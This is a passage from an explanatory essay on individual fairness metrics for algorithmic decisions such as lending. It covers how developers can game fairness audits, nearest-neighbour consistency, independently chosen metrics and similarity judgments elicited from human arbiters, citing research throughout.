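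A lender who wants to harm a group would fold the interval where the group's members cluster. If Gus and Hal belong to that group, the lender now favours the weaker of the two. This is the self-fulfilling prophecy that led Dwork and colleagues to propose individual fairness.

As a side effect, folding lowers the chance of Ida, the best applicant, to that of Gus. Räz points out that the attack is worthwhile only for a lender who gains more from harming the group than it loses from such side effects. The attack also requires groups that cluster at different scores, since otherwise it hurts everyone alike. A local contraction is a similar attack that gives everyone in an interval the same score, erasing the differences between members of a group that clusters there.

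Räz notes that adding a group fairness measure would block some of these attacks, but it would not block this one. Gus and Hal average 0.5 before the fold and 0.3 after it, and so do Fay and Ida, so statistical parity holds throughout. An auditor would have to check separately whether better applicants get better chances, because neither the individual fairness test nor statistical parity requires it.

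### Distances inside a learned representation

Sometimes there is no score to start from. Dwork and colleagues mention AALIM, a project to help cardiologists diagnose patients by looking at how other physicians had assessed similar patients. Its data included heart sounds and ultrasound videos, and nobody can write down a sensible weight for each feature of such data. Developers often use an encoder instead, a neural network that turns each record into a list of numbers called a representation. The distance between two people is then the distance between their representations.

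If the encoder is part of the model under test, this comes close to the induced metric. Let r(x) be a person's representation, and suppose the model's last step is a weighted sum, h(x) = w · r(x). Then

|h(x) − h(y)| = |w · (r(x) − r(y))| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖r(x) − r(y)‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights. If that length is at most 1, the model passes whatever its encoder has learned, including an encoder that separates people by race. If the length is 5, the developer can multiply every representation by 5 and divide the weights by 5. The outputs stay exactly the same, and the model now passes.

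Cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists and ignores their lengths, closes this loophole, but it still depends on the model, as measurements by Ding and colleagues show. They used cosine distances to calculate each training method's own limit on differences in predictions. On MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, the limit ranged from 0.275 for their method to 0.416 for another, about 1.5 times as much. On a second database, eICU, one method moved from last of seven to first when all seven had the same limit.

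The shared allowance on MIMIC-III was 0.275, almost exactly the average that their own method produced. Even so, a rival method, GradNorm, exceeded the allowance by less on average (0.193, against 0.224 for their method). Their audit is looser than individual fairness because it compares one patient's score on one task, such as predicting death, with another patient's score on a different task.

### Keeping the similarity rule outside the encoder

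A model can use a learned representation that doesn't determine who is similar. In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020) have a regulator write a similarity rule, a data producer train the encoder, and a data consumer train a classifier on the encoder's output.

The regulator's rule applies to people's recorded features, before any encoding. For example, two people might count as similar if they match on every category except race and their numerical features, such as income, differ by no more than a set amount. For each person x, the producer then computes

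ε = the largest value of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ over everyone x′ who is similar to x,

where f is the encoder and the distance is the largest difference on any one number in the two lists. There are infinitely many possible people x′, so the producer finds the maximum with an exact optimisation method instead of checking them one by one. The consumer has to prove that the classifier gives the same decision to every representation within ε of f(x). If the proof succeeds, everyone similar to x gets the same decision as x.

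The encoder cannot weaken the regulator's rule. If it pushes apart two people who differ only in race, ε grows, and the consumer has to prove the same result for a larger region, which makes certificates harder to obtain. In the experiments, under a rule that combined categories and numerical features, an ordinary encoder on a health dataset allowed certificates for 24.7% of the people tested. An encoder trained with the rule raised this to 97.3%, and accuracy stayed at 80.7%. On a crime dataset, the share rose from 6.2% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.5%. A person without a certificate may still have been treated fairly, because the region within ε also contains points that no similar person's features would produce.

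The consumer doesn't need to know the similarity rule, but it then has to trust the producer's value of ε. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their approach fails if the producer is an adversary. For instance, if the producer reports an ε of zero, the consumer has to prove only that x gets the same decision as x, which is true of every classifier.

If the producer is honest, a classifier that decides by race can fail. But if postcode is one of the categories that must match, the rule never compares people from different postcodes, so a classifier that relies on postcode can pass.

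A rule about recorded features is of little use for photographs, because changing a person's skin colour changes a large share of the pixels. In *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) instead use a generative model, a network that produces images, to find the people similar to a given person. They vary a sensitive attribute inside the generative model and train a representation that keeps the resulting variants close together. A classifier can fail this test because its own outputs do not determine who counts as similar. But the test covers only variations that the generative model has learned to produce. If the generative model renders some faces badly, a fairness certificate based on it is weak evidence of how the classifier treats people with such faces.

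*FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) lets the model affect similarity during training but not in the final evaluation. The method is designed for networks of linked records, such as researchers who have co-written papers, where experts have judged the similarity of only some pairs. A second model predicts more similar pairs from the main model's current representations. The main model then trains on the enlarged list, and the cycle repeats 15 times.

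This could entrench a mistake, because the second network is less likely to pair two similar people if the model wrongly places them far apart. Salganik and colleagues partly counter this by adding some pairs at random, mainly so that the list includes people the experts never judged. More importantly, they evaluate the result against a separate similarity measure computed from the original features, so a model can do badly on the evaluation. The features here stand in for the experts' judgements. On the network of researchers, their measure of bias fell from about 32,600 to 2,800, while the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell from 0.92 to 0.78. On a smaller citation network called Cora, an older method that used only the given pairs had slightly less bias than theirs (239 against 261).

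### Similarity measured by a language model

Language models raise the same problem with text. In *Metric-Fair Prompting*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to treat similar medical cases similarly. They used 1,273 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a dataset in the style of American medical licensing exams. Most of the questions describe a patient.

Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-4B, to turn each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and paired each question with its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity. A larger model from the same family, Qwen3-14B, then answered both questions together. It was prompted to pick out the decisive clinical features, score each option, give similar scores to similar cases, and not rely on attributes such as age, gender or race. If a question appeared in several pairs and got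 conflicting answers, the model reviewed them and kept the one in which it expressed more confidence.

Accuracy rose from 68% with one question at a time to 84% with pairs, but this is not evidence of fairness. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy and never count how often two similar cases got scores further apart than the metric allows. The prompt includes the fairness condition as an instruction, but nothing checks whether the model follows it, so no model could fail, however unfair. The comparison also doesn't show that the fairness instruction caused the gain, since the new prompt changed several other things, including the number of questions and the review step.

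One could make this a real test by fixing the distances from Qwen3-4B and comparing them with the differences between Qwen3-14B's scores. Qwen3-14B could fail, because its answers have no effect on the other model's embeddings. The result would still depend on what the embeddings capture. They may place two questions close together when the only difference is that one patient is pregnant, which can change the right treatment. And if the smaller model places men's and women's descriptions of the same chest pain far apart, the test would allow the larger one to treat them differently. Qwen3-14B may well share such associations, since both models come from the same family.

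When a model answers in free text, the output distance D may also depend on a learned measure. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compares three measures of text similarity for detecting unfair differences between responses. Under latent semantic analysis, which is based on the words that tend to occur together, GPT-4o mini failed 8,149 of 10,858 tests, or 75%. The other two measures, one of which uses the language model BERT, gave average failure rates below 25%. The paper recommends the measure that found the most failures, but a higher count could also mean that the measure reacts to harmless differences in wording, so it needs to be checked against people's judgements of the same responses.

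### Nearest neighbours in place of a metric

Many auditors have no metric for the task, so they check whether the model treats each person like that person's nearest neighbours in the data. Some methods for reducing unfairness likewise enforce the fairness condition only among neighbours, which Pérez-Peralta and colleagues describe as a trade-off between fairness and efficiency.

The usual measure is consistency. For each person, the auditor finds the absolute difference between the model's output for that person and its average output for their k nearest neighbours. Consistency is 1 minus the average of these differences, so a score of 1 means that every person's output equals their neighbours' average.

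The neighbours don't come from the model's outputs, so the audit is not circular in the way an induced metric is. But auditors typically find them using the same features as the model, which can hide discrimination. Suppose the data record each applicant's capacity and group, with group coded as 0 or 1, and k is 1. Group then dominates the distances. Ben has almost the same capacity as Ana but is 1.00 away because he is in the other group, so Ana's nearest neighbour is Dee, at 0.45. If the auditor leaves group out, Ana's nearest neighbour is Ben.

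| Lender | Consistency with capacity and group | Consistency with capacity alone |
|---|---|---|
| Openly discriminating lender | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Original lender | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Competitor who follows capacity | 0.55 | 0.95 |

When the features include group, the ranking reverses and the openly discriminating lender gets a perfect score, because the audit only compares people within the same group. Removing the group column may not be enough in real data, because postcode and other features can still place members of a group near one another.

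Averaging can hide unfairness too. If Ben has a 30% chance of a loan and his two nearest neighbours have 0% and 60%, their average is 30% and the measured gap is zero. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2025) warn about this and also found that consistency is sensitive to the choice of distance. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues cite the warning but use the measure.

Researchers are also free to choose the number of neighbours. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use 5, while *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), an audit of how anonymising data affects fairness, uses 100. In a dataset of 1,000 people, 100 neighbours are a tenth of the population.

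### How stable the neighbours are

Small errors in the data can change who counts as a neighbour, and the audit result may then change even though the model has not. Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, works out how large the errors can be before this happens.

If errors move each person's position in the data by at most ε, the distance between any two people changes by at most 2ε. A person's separation margin is the distance to their nearest non-neighbour minus the distance to their furthest neighbour. The first distance can shrink by up to 2ε and the second can grow by up to 2ε, so the margin falls by at most 4ε. A person whose original margin is larger than 4ε therefore keeps the same neighbours and the same audit score. For example, if the tenth neighbour is 0.30 away and the next person is 0.35 away, the margin is 0.05, and any ε below 0.0125 leaves the neighbours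 unchanged.

Maity's measure of instability, audit volatility, is the average amount by which a person's audit score changes when random errors of this kind affect the data. If the audit averages over k neighbours and each comparison scores between 0 and 1, then

volatility ≤ (expected number of people who leave or join the neighbours) / k.

Replacing one neighbour out of ten counts as two changes, one person leaving and one joining, so the limit is 0.2.

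Maity tested this on three datasets, about income, bank marketing and reoffending, using a logistic regression, 10 neighbours and 30 rounds of random errors. With ε at 0.05, no distance changed by more than 0.066, below the theoretical limit of 0.10, and volatility also stayed below its limit throughout. The reoffending dataset, COMPAS, was the least stable because the people in it had smaller separation margins. An auditor should therefore check whether small changes in the features would alter a consistency score on such data.

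Maity also compared ways of combining the neighbours' results. The median and an average that drops extreme values were more stable than using only the worst neighbour. But using only the worst neighbour comes closest to individual fairness, which requires every pair to pass. An auditor who chooses the median for its stability may discard the comparison that would have supported someone's complaint.

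Stability also doesn't show that the neighbours are the right people to compare. In the example with four applicants, the separation margins are about 0.55 when the data include group and between 0.35 and 0.40 when they don't. The audit that includes group is therefore more stable, even though it gives the discriminating lender a perfect score.

### Smoothing a model toward its neighbours

A developer who knows which neighbours the auditor will use can adjust the model to give them similar scores. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues do this openly to reduce unfairness. They link each person to their nearest neighbours by straight-line distance and smooth the model's scores along the links. They then use the same distance to measure consistency.

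Across three standard datasets, this improved consistency by about 4.5 percentage points on average compared with a logistic regression, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The other measure of individual fairness, the 99th percentile of the ratio of output distance to the distance between people, fell by only 0.006. The smoothed model therefore improved on the average comparison with neighbours but not much on the most unequal pairs.

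Pérez-Peralta and colleagues used one distance throughout, which they chose "for simplicity", so that they could compare methods on equal terms. But they say that choosing a distance requires deep knowledge of the domain, and that forming the links with a different distance might improve consistency under the original one. They leave this for future work, so their experiments don't show how much the results would change if a regulator chose another distance.

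A model that scores people at random or treats near-identical applicants very differently would do badly in a nearest-neighbour audit, but one that discriminates smoothly can do well. If a lender lowers everyone's chance of a loan a little with each mile from the city centre, neighbours get nearly the same treatment. Equally reliable borrowers near the centre and far from it get very different chances, but the audit never compares them.

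## Requiring the metric to come from outside the model

The obvious way to stop a model from shaping the metric that judges it is to take the choice of metric away from the developer. Dwork and colleagues assumed something close to this when they expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply d. As an explicit rule, an independence requirement has three parts. Whoever chooses the metric must

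1. fix it before seeing the model,
2. be someone other than the developer, and
3. make no use of the model's outputs, including any records that contain them.

This requirement rules out the induced metric. Let R(h) be the metric that the whole process would produce if the developer submitted model h. Under the requirement, R(h) is the same for every h, because the person who chooses the metric has no information about the model. Under the degenerate rule, R(h) = d_h, which changes with the model. For example, the original lender's outputs for Ana and Dee are 0.10 apart, and the competitor's are 0.45 apart. No fixed metric can assign both distances to the same pair, so a process that always returns the induced metric must use information about the model.

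A fixed metric may happen to equal d_h for one model, which is harmless. A metric like the discrete one also meets the requirement, even though every model passes under it.

### What goes wrong when one part is missing

Using the model's outputs makes the test circular. The other two parts of the requirement matter because nobody can tell from a table of distances how its author arrived at them. A regulator who writes the metric years after the model went into use may have ignored the model completely, but will find this hard to prove. If the metric was published before the model existed, the date proves that it wasn't based on the model. The early date also prevents subtler influence. If the regulator's staff first read that the lender's model relies on postcode, they may start to think of postcode as a normal thing for a lender to consider and give it a weight in the metric.

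Requiring the metric to be written before the model is built does not help if the developer writes it. The openly discriminating lender can decide to approve one group with probability 0.90 and the other with 0.10, publish a metric that puts the groups 0.80 apart, and then build the model. This metric equals the induced metric even though the lender wrote it before the model had any outputs.

Even an honest regulator who has never seen the model can unknowingly copy part of d_h by fitting the distances to past approvals that the lender's model made.

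Developers can also defeat the requirement by testing a model under many metrics and choosing a favorable one, like the lender with fifty logistic regressions. Even if twenty outside bodies each publish a metric for loans without having seen the lender's model, the lender can test its model under all twenty and report one that the model passes.

In the earlier example, where a test passed 90% of fair models and 10% of unfair ones, a pass under one metric raised the odds of fairness from 3:1 to 27:1. A pass is weaker evidence if the lender tried twenty metrics and reported only a favorable result. If the twenty results are independent, an unfair model passes at least one test with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and a fair model almost certainly does, so the reported pass raises the odds only to about 3.4:1. Real metrics for the same task would overlap, so shopping for a metric would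 help the lender less than this. A regulator can prevent such shopping by making lenders register one metric before testing or publish every result.

There is also a moral argument for settling the metric early. Cerbone (2021), in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, takes it from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined members of a society choosing the rules by which they will all be judged. Cerbone argues that people have some reason to accept an algorithm's decisions if everyone subject to them agreed on the metric beforehand. This is a stricter condition than independence from the model, since a regulator can write an independent metric without consulting any borrowers.

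### A learner that sees only samples of the metric

A developer who doesn't hold the metric still has to satisfy it. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, studied how little of the metric the developer needs to see to do this. In their setting, a regulator or a panel of experts designs the metric, perhaps using facts such as race that the developer is not allowed to have. The developer's learning algorithm receives only a random sample of pairs of people, each with a distance that may be wrong for that pair but is correct on average.

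No algorithm can guarantee individual fairness from such a sample, since it says nothing definite about the pairs left out. Kim and colleagues therefore ask for fairness on average within many sets of pairs, which they call metric multifairness. If f(x) is the model's prediction for person x, then for every set S in some large collection C,

average of |f(x) − f(y)| over S ≤ average of d(x, y) over S + τ,

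where τ is a small allowance.

Whether a model passes can depend on which sets of pairs are checked. Across all six pairs of loan applicants, the average distance is about 0.32 under the capacity metric and about 0.38 in the original lender's outputs. With τ = 0.10, the lender passes. On the set containing only two pairs, Ana and Ben, and Cal and Dee, the averages are 0.05 and 0.55, and the lender fails badly. Kim and colleagues similarly warn against comparing only whole racial groups. If one group has better credit on average, a model could favour all its members, including the unqualified ones, over qualified members of another group. They want C to include every set that a simple enough computation, such as a short decision tree, can pick out.

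Their algorithm needs a number of sampled distances roughly proportional to

log(|C| / δ) / (γτ²),

where |C| is the number of sets, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and γ is the smallest share of pairs that any set contains. Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand sets to a million less than doubles the sample. Halving τ quadruples it. The complexity of the metric doesn't appear in the formula at all, so the guarantee holds even for a metric that no algorithm could learn. They also proved that the dependence on log |C| is unavoidable: with far fewer samples, an algorithm's predictions are hardly better than if it had seen none of the metric.

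The guarantee gives individuals some protection. If the average distance in a set is at most ε, then for any p, at least a fraction 1 − p of its pairs satisfy the original condition with an extra allowance of (ε + τ)/p. With ε = 0.02, τ = 0.03 and p = 0.25, at least three quarters of the pairs exceed their permitted distance by no more than 0.20. Ben and Ana could be in the remaining quarter, and Ben would then have good reason to complain even though the model meets its guarantee.

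The same algorithm can adjust a finished model's predictions for a fixed list of people. Kim and colleagues suggest that an advertising platform could use it this way, letting advertisers state the policy they want and then imposing the fairness condition on the results. The developer doesn't need to cooperate or even know the metric.

### Building a metric from an arbiter's comparisons

Someone still has to produce the distances. In Ilvento's procedure, they come from a human fairness arbiter who looks at people and never sees a model, so the procedure meets the requirement if the developer has no part in choosing the arbiter.

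1. Pick a reference person.
2. Sort everyone else by distance from the reference person, using only questions of the form "is the reference person more like b or more like c?"
3. Ask for a numerical distance for the first and last people in the sorted list. If the two numbers differ by more than a chosen error α, split the list in half and repeat for each half.
4. Once the ends of a stretch differ by at most α, give everybody in it the smaller of the two numbers.
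5. Take the difference between two people's numbers as the distance between them.

Suppose Ana is the reference person, the arbiter judges by capacity to repay, and α is 0.05. Sorted by distance from Ana, the list is Ana (0), Ben (0.05), Dee (0.45) and Cal (0.50). After one split, Ana and Ben both get 0, and Dee and Cal both get 0.45. The estimated metric therefore puts the two people in each group at distance 0 and the other four pairs at 0.45. Only the distance between Ben and Dee is too large, by 0.05.

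Ilvento calls such an estimate an α-submetric, meaning that no distance exceeds the true one by more than α. The original lender fails under it on the same four pairs as under the true metric. The competitor that follows capacity exactly now fails too, because it treats Ana and Ben slightly differently. So understating distances is safe, but some fair models fail, and to pass they have to treat people more alike than the true metric requires.

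Sorting N people takes on the order of N log N comparisons. For 1,000 applicants, this is about 10,000 easy questions, whereas a full table would need 499,500 distances. The number of numerical answers needed grows only with the larger of 1/α and log N.

If Ana is the only reference person, two people who are equally far from her get a distance of zero from each other, even if they differ greatly. Ilvento therefore repeats the procedure with several reference people and keeps the largest estimate for each pair. This estimate is still too large by at most α, because none of the individual estimates is too large by more than that. If people in the well-populated regions have at least 4% of the population close by, about 155 randomly chosen reference people will cover those regions with 95% probability, however large the population is. To extend the metric to people the arbiter has never seen,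 Ilvento assumes that a computer can learn from examples whether someone is within a given distance of a reference person.

If arbiters may also answer "too close to call", the number of numerical answers they must give no longer grows with the population, but the resulting metric has a larger error.

### Auditors who point to unfair pairs

A regulator may recognise unfair treatment without being able to quantify how similar two people are. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) models a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it". In each round, k people apply, and a learning algorithm assigns each a probability of being chosen. The regulator then lists every pair of applicants whose probabilities differ by more than the distance between them. The algorithm receives this list but not the distances.

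Gillen and colleagues assume that the hidden metric is a Mahalanobis distance, the ordinary straight-line distance after stretching and rotating the space of features. Under this assumption, with m features, the algorithm exceeds a permitted distance by more than ε in at most about k²m² log(m/ε) rounds, however long it runs. Over T rounds, the reward it loses compared with the best fair policy grows roughly as √T. The fairness condition compares only people in the same round, so the algorithm can improve as it learns, even if it treats an applicant in June differently from a similar applicant in May.

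*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2020) requires much less from the auditor, who names one unfair pair in each round or reports that there is none. The distances behind these judgments need not obey the triangle inequality or follow any formula. Over T rounds, the number of rounds with a violation grows roughly as √T, so violations become rarer as a share of all rounds. The number of extra classification errors, compared with the best policy that is fair in every round, grows at roughly the same rate. If the applicants are random draws from one population, the average of all the policies used is also approximately fair to most pairs of new people from that population. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) adds algorithms that run efficiently whenever ordinary learning problems can be solved efficiently, including when the learner gets only partial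 information.

Auditors of this kind have to see the model's outputs to object to them. They can still be independent of the model if the outputs affect only which pairs they report, and not their idea of similarity. Gillen and colleagues guarantee this by fixing the metric before the first round. Bechavod and colleagues drop the guarantee. Their auditor sees the current policy, and both the auditor and the distance used may change from round to round. Suppose an auditor decides in every round that two people differ exactly as much as the policy has just treated them differently. This auditor is using the metric induced by the policy and so never reports anyone, and the theorem holds with zero violations.

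Even an honest auditor's judgment of similarity can be influenced by the model's decisions. Someone who sees that the model approved Ana and refused Ben may look for a difference between them and find one. A regulator can guard against this by having some auditors judge how similar a pair is before they see how the model treated it, and comparing their answers with those of auditors who saw the decisions first.

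### What people answer

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, collect the judgments before training. They show people pairs of individuals and offer four answers: treat the two alike, treat the first at least as well as the second, treat the second at least as well as the first, or no constraint. The answers need not fit any metric, and different people may contradict one another. The algorithm looks for the most accurate model that keeps violations below a set level, giving more weight to constraints that more people want. Jung and colleagues prove that the algorithm can come as close as desired to the best such model, and that with enough data the average violation in the sample is close to the average in the population.

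The answers about who should do at least as well as whom can rule out models that satisfy individual fairness. For example, the model that approves people with probability one minus their capacity satisfies individual fairness under the capacity metric, but it violates the constraint that Ana should do at least as well as Cal.

In 2019, they tried a simpler version on 43 undergraduates. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS reoffending data and said whether the two should get equal predictions. The students saw neither a model's scores nor whether the defendants had reoffended, so their answers meet all three parts of the requirement. The students produced 1,432 constraints, about 33 per person.

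Without constraints, the best model was wrong 32% of the time. Some students' constraints could be nearly satisfied with slightly more errors, while enforcing others' reduced accuracy as much as mixing in random guesses would. The number of constraints explained only part of this difference. Among students who had chosen about 16 constraints each, the models' error rates still differed by almost 8 percentage points at the same level of enforcement. A lender that could pick its own arbiter from such a group could therefore come close to choosing its own metric. The students were also not the people affected by the predictions, and Jung and colleagues warn against drawing policy conclusions from their answers.

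Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, separated two questions that a metric combines: who is similar, and how far apart similar people's scores may be. Using profiles that left out race, ten annotators judged similarity for 500 pairs of African-American defendants from COMPAS, and ten did so for 500 pairs of white defendants. Agreement was 0.55 for the first set and 0.51 for the second, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Shah fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the majority answers for each group.

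For the permitted gap, 30 Black and 30 white respondents each looked at 200 pairs of similar defendants and said whether the difference in their risk scores was acceptable. The typical Black respondent accepted a gap of 0.039 half the time, and the typical white respondent accepted a gap of 0.063 half the time. These figures suggest that the Black respondents were stricter, but a second summary of the answers gave a difference that could easily have been zero. Agreement within each group was only about 0.4.

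This is more agreement than chance would give but far less than we would expect if there were a single true metric, and Ilvento's main results assume one arbiter or complete agreement. Shah's second task also departs slightly from the requirement, because a logistic regression supplied the scores that respondents saw. The respondents didn't judge the models that Shah later tested, but the range of gaps they saw may have influenced what they found acceptable.

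### Biased judges and hard comparisons

Two of Fleisher's four objections to individual fairness apply directly to metrics that people supply. He argues that psychological evidence shows people have implicit biases they are unaware of. Asking more people reduces random error but not a shared bias. Suppose each arbiter's estimate of Ben's capacity typically has a random error of 0.20, and every arbiter also rates people in Ben's group 0.30 too low. Averaging the estimates of 100 arbiters reduces the random error to about 0.02, but the average estimate of Ben's capacity is still about 0.45 instead of 0.75, as it was under the biased credit bureau.

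Fleisher knew of no work on individual fairness that dealt explicitly with implicit bias, but Ilvento proposes a check for it. The interviewer asks the arbiter whether a sensitive feature, such as race, should affect a particular comparison. If the arbiter says no, other arbiters judge the same comparison with that feature removed or changed, and a different judgment suggests bias. The check misses biases that operate through other information, such as a name or neighbourhood.

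Hiding race from everyone also has a drawback. The students in 2019 could see each defendant's race, so a student who believed that police arrest Black people more readily could give less weight to a Black defendant's record. Shah's annotators could not make this correction for an individual defendant, because the profiles they saw left race out.

Where arbiters disagree slightly, Ilvento suggests taking the smallest of their distances for each pair. An arbiter who wrongly sees Ana and Ben as very different then has no effect as long as one colleague sees them correctly. This protects Ben from one arbiter's prejudice, but not from a prejudice they all share. Fleisher suggests adding group fairness measures, which can reveal a bias that shows up only across many people. Here they would show that a model built on the biased estimates approves Ben's group much less often than Ana's, a gap that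 would have to be explained.

The other objection about people's answers is that some values have no common scale. Fleisher imagines an admissions committee comparing Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, with Claire, who has won science competitions. Their grades and test scores are the same, and the committee cannot decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points. She is now a slightly better candidate than before, but the committee still can't decide between her and Bridget.

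Let A be an ideal applicant, B Bridget, C Claire before the retake and C+ Claire after it. If indecision means equal distance from the ideal, then

d(A, B) = d(A, C), d(A, B) = d(A, C+), and d(A, C+) < d(A, C).

No three numbers satisfy all of this, so no metric can represent the committee's judgment.

The argument depends on reading "we can't decide" as "exactly equal". Ilvento's arbiter who may answer "too close to call" need not mean that the distances are equal. If Claire is 0.31 from the ideal before the retake and 0.29 after it, and Bridget is at 0.30, an arbiter who can detect a difference of 0.02 but not one of 0.01 would answer exactly as the committee does. This works less well if the committee would stay undecided after a gain of 200 points, because the range that is too close to call must then be very wide, and the error in the metric grows with it.

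The four answers that Jung and colleagues offer avoid the difficulty more directly. A committee member can put no constraint between Bridget and Claire, and require that Claire do at least as well with the higher score as without it. These answers are consistent and need no numbers, but they give weaker protection because they don't limit how differently the model may treat Bridget and Claire. Fleisher considers it promising to replace the metric with a partial ranking of people by similarity, but he expects that approach to have the same weakness.

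### Whose moral judgment the metric contains

Fleisher also objects that nobody can write a metric without first making moral judgments about fairness. He counts a white applicant with a score of 1400 as similar to a black applicant with 1250 at the university that adds points to black applicants' test scores. Any definition of fairness based on individual fairness is therefore circular, he argues. Westen made a related complaint about equality in law.

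One reply is to stop claiming that individual fairness defines fairness and keep it as a method. People first judge which differences ought to matter, and the metric combines their judgments. Checking the inequality then identifies pairs that a model treats inconsistently with those judgments. Fleisher calls this reply promising, at least where a coherent metric exists. The method is enough for a certificate, because a regulator can test a loan model for unequal treatment without a theory of what fairness is.

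If every metric contains moral judgments, it matters who supplies the metric, because a lender that writes its own is deciding what it owes its own applicants. Requiring an independent metric gives this decision to somebody else, but doesn't ensure that they will decide well. Ilvento leaves the selection of arbiters to philosophy and public policy, and asks whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of them. Because each arbiter's metric can be stored separately, a regulator can later remove or add arbiters without starting again.

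A metric from outside the model may also be unsuitable because it contains no judgment about fairness. Dwork and colleagues suggested that AALIM, the system for comparing heart patients, might supply a metric for medicine. Fleisher doubts this because AALIM's designers were trying to help doctors make diagnoses and had no reason to consider which differences between patients would make it fair to treat them differently.

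### Passing an independent metric without treating people better

Fleisher's remaining objection is that similar treatment does not guarantee fairness. His example is a college that rejects every applicant, which treats them all alike and so passes wherever the metric comes from. He concludes that individual fairness is at best a necessary condition for fairness and should be used alongside other tests. On that view, failing under a sound independent metric is good evidence that a model is unfair, while passing counts in its favour but other evidence can outweigh it.

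Shah's experiments show a less obvious way to pass, which is to move every score towards 0.5. Shah did this to a trained model, leaving each score a tenth as far from 0.5 as before. Among the pairs tested, the share that broke the limits fell from 22% to zero. Accuracy stayed at 68.1% because every score stayed on the same side of 0.5, so no decision at that cutoff changed. If the original lender did this, Ana's 0.90 would become 0.54 and Ben's 0.30 would become 0.48. The gap of 0.06 is within the 0.063 that the typical white respondent accepted half the time. But if the lender then approves everyone above 0.5, Ana gets a loan and Ben does not.

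The squeezed scores are worse predictions. Their Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, rose from 0.211 to 0.244, close to the 0.25 that a score of 0.5 for everyone would produce. Shah therefore recommends reporting such losses next to the fairness result. For a lender, the auditor should also test each person's probability of actually getting a loan after any cutoff is applied.

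The standard may also leave out the comparisons that matter most. Shah fitted a separate metric for each racial group and compared defendants only within their own group. Shah points out that a model can satisfy such constraints while giving everybody in one group a score of 0 and everybody in the other a score of 1. This model would pass even if the people who judged similarity were honest, careful and independent of the developer, because nobody asked them to compare a Black defendant with a white one.

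## Constraints on what the metric may say and on its scale

An honest regulator who has never seen any lender's model could still choose a bad metric, such as the discrete metric or one that leaves out every comparison between racial groups. Regulators might therefore restrict the metric's content as well as its origin, by specifying which differences between people may count and how large the distances may be. If these rules excluded every metric induced by an unfair model, it would not matter who chose the metric.

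Suppose the lender picks the metric and the regulator checks only that it meets a published rule. Most of the rules below are ceilings on some distances, so if a metric meets the rule, every smaller metric does too. Under a ceiling, the lender gains nothing by designing a metric other than d_h, the one induced by its own model h. If h passes under some metric d that meets the rule, then d_h is no larger than d on any pair, so d_h meets the rule as well. The lender can therefore get a certificate exactly when d_h meets the rule, and an unfair model passes whenever the distances between its outputs respect the ceiling.

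### People who differ only in group membership

The simplest rule requires a distance of zero between any two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race or sex. Suppose Abe belongs to Ben and Cal's group but matches Ana on every other recorded feature, including a capacity to repay of 0.80. If the original lender approves Abe with probability 0.30, his distance from Ana under the induced metric is 0.60. The rule requires a distance of 0, so it excludes this metric, and the model fails under every metric the rule allows.

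The regulator has to apply the rule to possible applicants as well as actual ones. No two of the original four applicants differ only in group, so any table of distances between them meets the rule.

The postcode lender, who approves people with probability 0.10 + 0.50 × capacity + 0.40 × postcode, also meets it. If Abe lives in Ana's district, both get 0.90.

The rule is weak against the other degenerate metrics too. It excludes the discrete metric, which puts Ana and Abe at distance 1, but allows a nearly identical metric that puts twins at 0 and all other pairs at 1. It also allows any scale factor, because multiplying a distance of zero by 12, or by any other factor, leaves it at zero.

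### Learning which differences to ignore

Group membership leaves traces in many features, and nobody can list them all in advance. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, learn from examples which differences a metric should ignore. They represent each person as a list of numbers φ, often taken from a neural network, and assume that

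φ = A·u + B·v + noise,

where u stands for the person's sensitive traits and v for the traits that matter to the task.

Their first method, FACE, starts with groups of comparable people, who are alike in v. Subtracting one person's list from another's in the same group nearly cancels B·v and leaves mostly A·u. FACE finds the few directions along which these differences vary most, removes those directions, and measures distance in what remains.

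Suppose the lists contain only capacity and postcode, and experts supply pairs of equally reliable borrowers from different districts. Each pair differs only in postcode, so FACE deletes postcode. Ana and Ben are then 0.05 apart, and the postcode lender, which gives them 0.90 and 0.475, fails. But if the lender supplied the pairs, it could choose people from the same district with different capacities, and FACE would delete capacity instead.

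Careless pairing also causes error in the metric that more data cannot remove. The bound that Mukherjee and colleagues prove on this error shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but a term of 1/(r − 1) remains, where r compares how much the pairs vary in sensitive directions with how much they vary in other directions. This term is 0.10 when r is 11 and 0.50 when r is 3.

The second method, EXPLORE, handles badly matched examples better. People judge whether two individuals are comparable, and the method assumes that they say yes with probability 2/(1 + e^d), where d is the distance between the two individuals under the metric to be learned. That probability is 1 at distance 0, about 0.54 at distance 1 and about 0.09 at distance 3. EXPLORE then finds the metric that makes their answers most likely.

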